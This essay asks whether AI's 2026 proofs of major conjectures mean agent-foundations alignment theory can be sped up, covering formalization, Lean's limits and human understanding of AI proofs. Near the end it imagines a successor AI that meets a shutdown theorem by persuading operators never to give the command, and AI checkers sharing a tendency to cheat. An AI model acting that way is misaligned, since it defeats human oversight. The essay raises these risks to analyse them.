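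AI systems were no better at predicting their own progress. When someone asked Claude how likely an effort like Alpöge's was to succeed within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Hisano and Sornette's historical rate of about 1% a year for well-known open conjectures gives 0.11% for 40 days, roughly twice Claude's estimate. The estimate also did not account for the possibility that someone might be asking because the proof already existed.

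These misses have several causes. Forecasters who relied on how long earlier conjectures had stayed open were assuming that the number of researchers and their speed would change slowly. Those who thought the hypothesis required a long chain of new theory could defend a date decades away even if they expected much better AI. Others had not noticed how quickly results were building up. OpenAI's model had already proved that all the zeros lie within 3/8 of the critical line. Until then, mathematicians could not rule out zeros almost 1/2 away, which is as far as any zero could be.

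Aaronson had paid attention to that result. At a dinner the evening before the announcement, another guest guessed that AI would need several more years to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Aaronson answered that nobody should be sure of such things anymore. Anthropic had said in August only that it did not expect the techniques behind the 67.2% result to lead to a proof of the whole hypothesis. That prediction has held up so far, since Alpöge traces his argument to Stepanov.

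People then raised their expectations sharply. Within a week, the probability implied by one prediction market that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz considered this an overreaction, though he thought the earlier 5% had been too low. Treating the Riemann hypothesis as typical is much the same mistake as collecting only fast cases from the history of physics.

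### What AI compressed and what it inherited

When Alpöge and Claude began on 6 October, nearly all of the research between Riemann's paper and Alpöge's proof had already been done, so AI did not compress 167 years of serial research into six weeks. They had Weil's proof of the finite version of the problem for curves, Deligne's proof of the general case, and Stepanov's different proof for curves. They also had theta functions, which mathematicians have studied since the early nineteenth century, and, according to Maier's summary of the ingredients, tools from across number theory. Rubinstein has compiled a census of the published results that the Lean proof uses.

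Alpöge and Claude did compress the work from OpenAI's determinant to the finished theorem. Nobody can say by how much, because no human has followed the same route unaided. If experts would have needed two years, Alpöge and Claude were about 18 times as fast, and if experts would have needed ten, about 89 times. The true factor could be outside this range, and it combines Claude's serial speed, the benefit of many agents, and Alpöge's choice of direction.

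The August result shows a short chain more clearly, because its logs record what each agent knew and when. A specialist who already had E2's brief might have needed a few weeks to do what E2 did in three and a half hours. If the work took two 40-hour weeks, E2 was about 22 times as fast, though that is a guess about one researcher on one problem. The same specialist might also have seen a use for the negative eigenvalues without the coordinator's twelve-hour delay.

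The number of agents seems to have mattered much less than how good each one was. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on one theorem in September, then one agent per theorem on several hundred theorems in October. Anthropic's two essential contributors in August worked one after the other. E2 had to wait for another agent's failed construction, the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had to wait for their model to be trained, and Alpöge had to wait for an argument that did not exist until OpenAI's model produced it. Alpöge could start building on that argument the day OpenAI published it, without waiting for a journal, a conference or a new generation of students.

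## Whether fast proofs show that foundational insight can be compressed

One argument from the proofs of 2026 is that AI might also compress Soares's 25-year pieces of alignment research, because alignment theory is largely mathematical too. Forecasters had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035, and Alpöge and Claude found one in six weeks.

Yudkowsky, who expected safety research to need more serial depth than building AI, drew a narrower conclusion. In a November comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", and gave improving AI itself as an example. How far the methods extend to agent foundations depends on how much of that field's work can be tested.

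### What has to exist before a proof

Aaronson describes the problems in OpenAI's October release as "crisply-stated". Anyone who understood the terms knew what would count as a solution. Many questions in agent foundations are not yet that precise. One, from Altair's *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), is how to tell from examining a machine-learning system whether it is, or contains, an agent. An answer could help people evaluate the safety of real systems.

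Nobody can prove much about this until someone defines an agent, and the simplest definitions fail. If an agent is anything whose behaviour maximizes some quantity, a falling rock qualifies, because we can choose a quantity that equals one if the rock falls and zero if it does anything else. We could require an agent to reach the same outcome from many starting points, but a marble in a bowl does that too. We could require it to have an internal model of its surroundings, but then we have to say what makes one thing a model of another. An AI could prove correct theorems about any of these definitions without getting closer to an answer.

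Logical induction, one of the field's best-known successes, began with a question just as vague. *Agent foundations*, an overview of the field, asks how a mind can reason when it doesn't know all the implications of its beliefs. Ordinary probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of one, even if nobody could find the proof in a million years. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at Soares's institute proposed treating probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement is worth one if the statement is true, and its price is between zero and one. A theorem-prover keeps adding to the list of proved statements, and the prices change from day to day. A trader is any strategy that a computer can carry out reasonably fast. The prices are good enough if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

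Once they had this definition, Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can produce such prices, and that the prices have many properties researchers had wanted. For instance, the price of the claim that a distant digit of pi is a 7 settles near 10%, as long as no trader has a quick way to predict the digits. Today's best AI might well prove these theorems quickly if given the definition, but it is less clear that it would have thought of a market that nobody can beat from the original question alone.

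Definitions can be the hard part in ordinary mathematics too. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes one of his best theorems as "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries are right.

### An alignment conjecture that AI proved

AI has already helped with a problem in agent foundations that people had formulated. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two minds that make the same predictions but explain what they observe with different hidden quantities, or latents. They ask when one mind's latents must be functions of the other's, so that translation between them is possible. If an AI's concepts didn't translate into ours, it would be hard to tell it what we want.

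The simplest case has two observations, X and Y, such as measurements from opposite ends of a tank of gas. A latent is natural if it accounts for everything X and Y have in common and someone could learn it from either of them alone. The temperature of the gas comes close to meeting both conditions. If a natural latent is deterministic, either X or Y alone is enough to determine its exact value. A stochastic one may include some randomness, but anyone who knows X learns nothing more about it from Y, and vice versa.

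Real latents meet these conditions only approximately, so the theory has to measure the errors. Let I stand for the information that two things share and H for the uncertainty that remains about one thing. The total errors of a stochastic latent V and a deterministic latent G are then

V: I(X;Y|V) + I(V;X|Y) + I(V;Y|X)

G: I(X;Y|G) + H(G|X) + H(G|Y).

In each line, the first term is what X and Y still have in common after accounting for the latent. The other two terms measure how far the latent is from being learnable from X alone or from Y alone.

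Wentworth and Lorell took some time to choose between stochastic and deterministic latents. In the introduction they posted with *Natural Latents*, they recall that an earlier paper used stochastic latents and needed an awkward caveat throughout. They already knew that deterministic latents gave a cleaner theory, but worried that it would be less general. That worry would largely disappear if a deterministic natural latent existed whenever a stochastic one did. They announced a proof of this in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* and expected to base nearly all their later work on it, but two other researchers then found an invalid step.

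In August 2026, after about a month of experimenting with language models, Lorell posted a new proof in Lean. The proof shows that, for any X and Y with finitely many possible values, some deterministic latent has a total error of at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Lorell considered the argument too ugly to write out in prose. Others, most of them also using AI, lowered the constant to 698, 517, 96 and then below 7. One of them also showed that the constant must be greater than 2. The version with a constant below 7 came with a guide for human readers and a single proof rewritten from beginning to end.

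This is good evidence that AI can compress part of the work in agent foundations. Two specialists had failed to repair their proof, and one of them succeeded within a month of bringing in AI. But people had already supplied the idea of a natural latent, both versions of the definition, and the relation they hoped to prove between the two.

They also kept having trouble with the statement. One contributor disliked adding the errors together and wanted a version in which the deterministic latent had to explain at least as much of what X and Y share as the stochastic one did. Claude found a counterexample. Let X be a fair coin flip, and let Y be a copy of X that is occasionally wrong. Suppose a stochastic latent equals X one time in a thousand and is blank otherwise. It explains a thousandth of what X and Y share, with a thousandth of the error it would have if it always equaled X. A deterministic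 latent has to either explain nothing or have the full error, which is a thousand times as large.

Another contributor proved a version for more than two observations, then noticed that it applied to a weaker kind of natural latent than they had intended. The proof was correct, so Lean accepted it, but it proved a different theorem. One person who had used a lot of computing power on the problem admitted that it wasn't especially important to the wider research programme. If AI is best at questions that are easy to state, theorists may spend more of their time on those questions.

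A second example is closer to machine learning than to agent foundations. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) reports that agents at Resolution, an AI safety company, formalized a major theorem of algebraic geometry in Lean in about a week, writing 600,000 lines at an estimated cost of $135,000. The company then used the library to extend singular learning theory, which relates the geometry of a model's training to how well it generalizes. Clark thinks AI may help safety by making such mathematics affordable for a start-up. Here too the framework already existed, and the agents followed a 112-page plan based closely on published work.

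### Checking what a definition means

Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions mean what people intended. For the Riemann hypothesis this hardly matters, because mathematicians have agreed on the relevant definitions for generations. But as Altair points out in *Agent foundations*, mathematics doesn't require axioms or theorems to match anything in reality, whereas a theory of agents must match reality.

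Even when people have written out an argument in full, the Lean version may differ from it. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked ChatGPT to put a faulty proof into Lean. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The user's proof factored the expression wrongly, as (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might think the user's argument was sound.

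Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. In one place, the written proof bounds a quantity using four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. This mismatch casts no doubt on the main theorem, which Lean checked, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They also argue that no algorithm can resolve every possible ambiguity in mathematical prose. This result covers only the worst case, so people and AIs may still translate most texts correctly.

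In agent foundations, the difficulty often starts earlier, because there is no agreed text to translate. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) argued in March that formalization and judgement had become the main bottleneck in alignment research. Formalization here means turning a vague worry into a precise question. Putting known mathematics into Lean is a very different task, and it has become easy. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) describes doing this for an important theorem about fluids in about 48 hours.

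Africa's example of the first task is the "persona" of an AI model. A persona might be a state that the model's behaviour tends to return to, a hidden variable, or a cluster in its internal activity, and each choice leads to different mathematics. An AI can suggest twenty formalizations, but Africa thought people would still have to judge which one captured the worry. Africa expected AI to perhaps double the speed of this work, with no larger change within 18 months. Africa also noted that three of the team's five research agendas explicitly lacked the right precise questions.

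Suppose one of Soares's 25-year pieces takes 15 years of formalization and ten years of proofs. If AI makes formalization twice as fast and proofs 50 times as fast, the piece takes 7.7 years. Making the proofs instant would save only another ten weeks.

Africa acknowledged that the evidence for this estimate is weak. The factor of two was a guess, because there was no good benchmark for formalization. Africa also suspected that the automation of well-specified theory would lag 6 to 12 months behind empirical machine learning, which looks too cautious after October's proofs. That forecast concerned theorems people had already stated, so its apparent failure doesn't refute the claim about judgement, but it is a reason to put little weight on the 18 months.

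Fast proofs may also speed up formalization itself, because researchers often discover that a definition is wrong by trying to prove things with it. If someone in 1821 could have asked an AI to formalize Cauchy's false theorem about continuous functions in Lean, the AI would have failed to prove it and might have found a counterexample within hours. It might also have added an assumption that made the proof work. One participant in the work on natural latents complained that AIs add assumptions to make their task easier, but in Cauchy's case the added assumption could have been uniform convergence, the concept mathematicians were missing. Filippo Nuccio, who helps maintain Lean's mathematical library, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026) that formalizing mathematics helps people understand it better.

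A theorist could use AI in the same way to look for absurd consequences of a definition of agency. This would probably eliminate bad definitions much faster than people do now, but it wouldn't show that a surviving definition was right. Someone would also still have to recognize that a consequence was absurd, because a computer can detect a contradiction, but a definition that counts a marble as an agent need not contain one, and Lean would accept it.

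### New concepts inside the proofs

AI can do some of the conceptual work itself, not only fill in details after people have done it. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture needed a code, which here means a way of writing down a proposed solution so that a test can detect errors by reading only a few places. Specialists had been using the long code and a more compact one called the short code. OpenAI's model invented one so unlike these that Moshkovitz called it "alien craziness". She suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist, but thought there was a lot to learn from this one.

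The Riemann proof is an even better example because it depended on finding the right concept to replace Stepanov's repeated vanishing. Claude worked out how long the chain of theta lifts should be. In the letter announcing the proof, Alpöge describes this as one of tens of such moments.

If foundational insight means a concept that lets people see a problem properly, Claude seems to have contributed some. But Claude could test a concept by seeing whether it led to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean could check. Wiles had the same advantage when he developed new theory to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Theorists might get similar help from AI by choosing a target theorem that nobody could prove without the missing concept. Natural latents provided a modest target of this kind. For agency as a whole, people may not be able to state the target theorem until they have much of the concept.

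Another test is whether mathematicians adopt the AI's concepts for other purposes. One alignment theorist wrote that it would be surprising and alarming if mathematicians began reading many concepts directly from a model's reasoning and using them in further theory. The codes and the chained theta lifts are too new for this test, but *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that mathematicians have already built on AI's earlier results about unit distances and the zeros of the zeta function.

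### How well people understand the proofs

On the night of the October release, Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper too badly written for anyone to read without AI's help. It relied on earlier work without explaining how that work could apply despite known impossibility results. Aaronson wrote the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs so far. Nine days later, Avigad and colleagues, all experts in formal proof, still called most of the written versions impenetrable and said that many differed from their Lean counterparts in subtle or significant ways.

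The Riemann proof was harder still. After reading Alpöge's short note about the argument, one expert told Quanta Magazine, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization." According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), Alpöge himself is still absorbing the mathematics. An AI-written version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages. A mathematician who read 50 pages every working day would need 20 years to finish it, far longer than AI took to find the proof.

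Nobody seems to have counted how many of the October proofs people have since come to understand. The best available figures are about length. Anthropic's later Lean version of the Riemann proof is more than 200 times shorter than the first. Shortening the prose by the same factor would leave about 1,100 pages, roughly a month of reading at 50 pages a day. Alpöge's intuition was that people would simplify the argument massively, probably soon. However, shorter code isn't necessarily clearer. Hexagon, a new server for mathematical preprints, asks contributors to disclose how much of an AI-written text they understand, which may eventually produce better data.

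AI can also help explain proofs. When Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra model what the test in the Unique Games proof was supposed to guarantee, it assembled an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper. But people may have to redo much of the work to get something they can use. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize results about packing spheres in higher dimensions. According to Avigad and colleagues, the team already working on the eight-dimensional case found it easier to discard the AI's code and redo the formalization properly, still with a lot of AI assistance, than to clean it up.

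Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems the residue of mathematical work and human understanding its product. Someone who cares only about preventing an AI disaster may not share that view, but understanding still matters to them because it affects how soon a theory is ready. If people choose the next definition, they need to know why the last one failed. A theory that needs ten rounds of revision, with three months for people to absorb each, takes at least two and a half years even if every proof arrives overnight. In that case, the time people spend understanding adds to the share of the work that moves at human speed.

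### Relying on a theory that people have not absorbed

AIs could instead use the theory themselves. They already build on one another's results without waiting for people, as the agents that produced August's zeta function result did. An AI researcher might develop a theory of agency, apply it to the design of its successor, and give people a Lean proof that the successor is safe.

People would then have to trust the definition of "safe". Suppose the theorem states that the successor never resists a command to shut down. A successor that persuaded its operators never to give the command would satisfy the theorem, and operators who had not studied the definition might not notice the loophole. People would also have to trust that the theorem's assumptions held for the actual system, including its billions of learned numbers and its hardware, which Lean can't check. If they asked an AI to check,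 they would be relying on the honesty of a system whose successor they were trying to make safe.

The same worry came up on a small scale with natural latents. One person asked two AI models to check Lorell's proof for tricks, and joked that the result was probably real unless the models were conspiring. Someone replied that the models wouldn't need to conspire, because if a model was inclined to cheat when it wrote the proof, another model might pick up the same inclination from reading it.

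A third participant had a better safeguard, having written out the conjecture in Lean without AI before Lorell's post appeared. With a little extra code, Lorell's proof also proved that version and passed a checking program designed to withstand deliberate cheating, so the participant didn't need to trust anything an AI had written.

People could extend this approach to alignment by learning only the definitions and the final theorem, and leaving the proof to machines. Engineers already rely on many theorems whose proofs they have never read. Leaving out the proof would reduce what people had to learn, perhaps from thousands of pages to a few dozen. But they would have to understand those pages very well, and they would still need evidence from outside mathematics that a real AI system met the theorem's assumptions.

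### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether AI can find a new framework by seeing whether a model trained only on knowledge up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes this version of the test from a report on talkie, a language model trained on old texts.

The cutoff date for the training texts matters a great deal because Einstein's first idea for general relativity and the mathematics of curved spaces were both in print by the end of 1911. A model trained on texts up to then would still have to connect the two and find the right equations. That would be an extraordinary achievement, but the model would not have to come up with the first insight itself. To test for that as well, developers would have to end the training texts before Einstein's 1907 article.

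The people running the test would also know the answer. If the model proposed a thousand theories and a physicist picked the one that matched Einstein's, the model would have shown that it could generate the right theory but not that it could recognize it. Einstein himself wrote down the correct equations for weak fields in 1912 and then rejected the approach. A fair test would require the model to choose one theory and defend it. The model could use the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit as evidence, since astronomers had measured it long before 1911. Theorists of agency have no comparable measurement that a correct definition would explain.

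Developers have to train such models from scratch because, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a modern model to behave as if it lived in the past doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge. Modern AI text-recognition systems can also insert recent facts when scanning old pages, so talkie's developers used older software. According to *Introducing talkie*, the model has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text published before 1931. Those texts include 15 years of writing about general relativity, so talkie can't take the 1911 test.

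Two other models come closer. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents TypewriterLM, whose training texts end in 1913. Its developers check for leaks with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If the model correctly recalls an event after 1913, later knowledge has probably got into its training texts. The other model, GPT-1900, was trained on 22 billion tokens of older text. Its developer then trained it to reason about experiments that nineteenth-century physics can't explain, such as the photoelectric effect. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* reports that one version scored 0.58 on the developer's physics test, and a later version did better. But someone who knew modern physics chose the experiments, whereas physicists around 1900 had to work out for themselves which of many odd results mattered.

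None of these models seems to have derived general relativity, but that is weak evidence of what the best AI could do. The systems that proved theorems in 2026 are far more capable, and there may not be enough writing from before 1911 to train a comparable model.

### What theorists expect now

Some alignment theorists still expect the work to take a very long time. One compared it to trying to reach the moon starting from ancient Greek technology. In this comparison, most of agent foundations is like mathematicians exploring whatever interests them, which would eventually lead to the calculus a moon mission needs, but very slowly. The same theorist thought that basic questions, such as what values are, had hardly been seriously investigated. AI could now speed up the exploring enormously, but for questions like that one, somebody would first have to work out what to ask.

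*Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* raises the possibility of mathematicians moving into alignment as AI takes over their usual work. One commenter doubts that newcomers can help much, arguing that the core of the problem requires both mathematics and careful introspection about how minds work, and that there is no feasible way to point newcomers at the parts that matter. If that is true, a prompt probably can't point an AI at those parts either. But people who can't describe a problem well enough to share it also can't easily show that it is the right problem.

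Vladimir Nesov argued in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that even if advanced AI arrives long before a research programme could finish, the unfinished programme can give future AI researchers a direction to continue in. Wentworth and Lorell's work is a small example, since they had defined natural latents and knew what they wanted to prove before AI could prove it. On Nesov's view, if theorists expect AI to take over proofs soon, they have more reason to work on definitions and questions now, even ones they don't expect to finish themselves.
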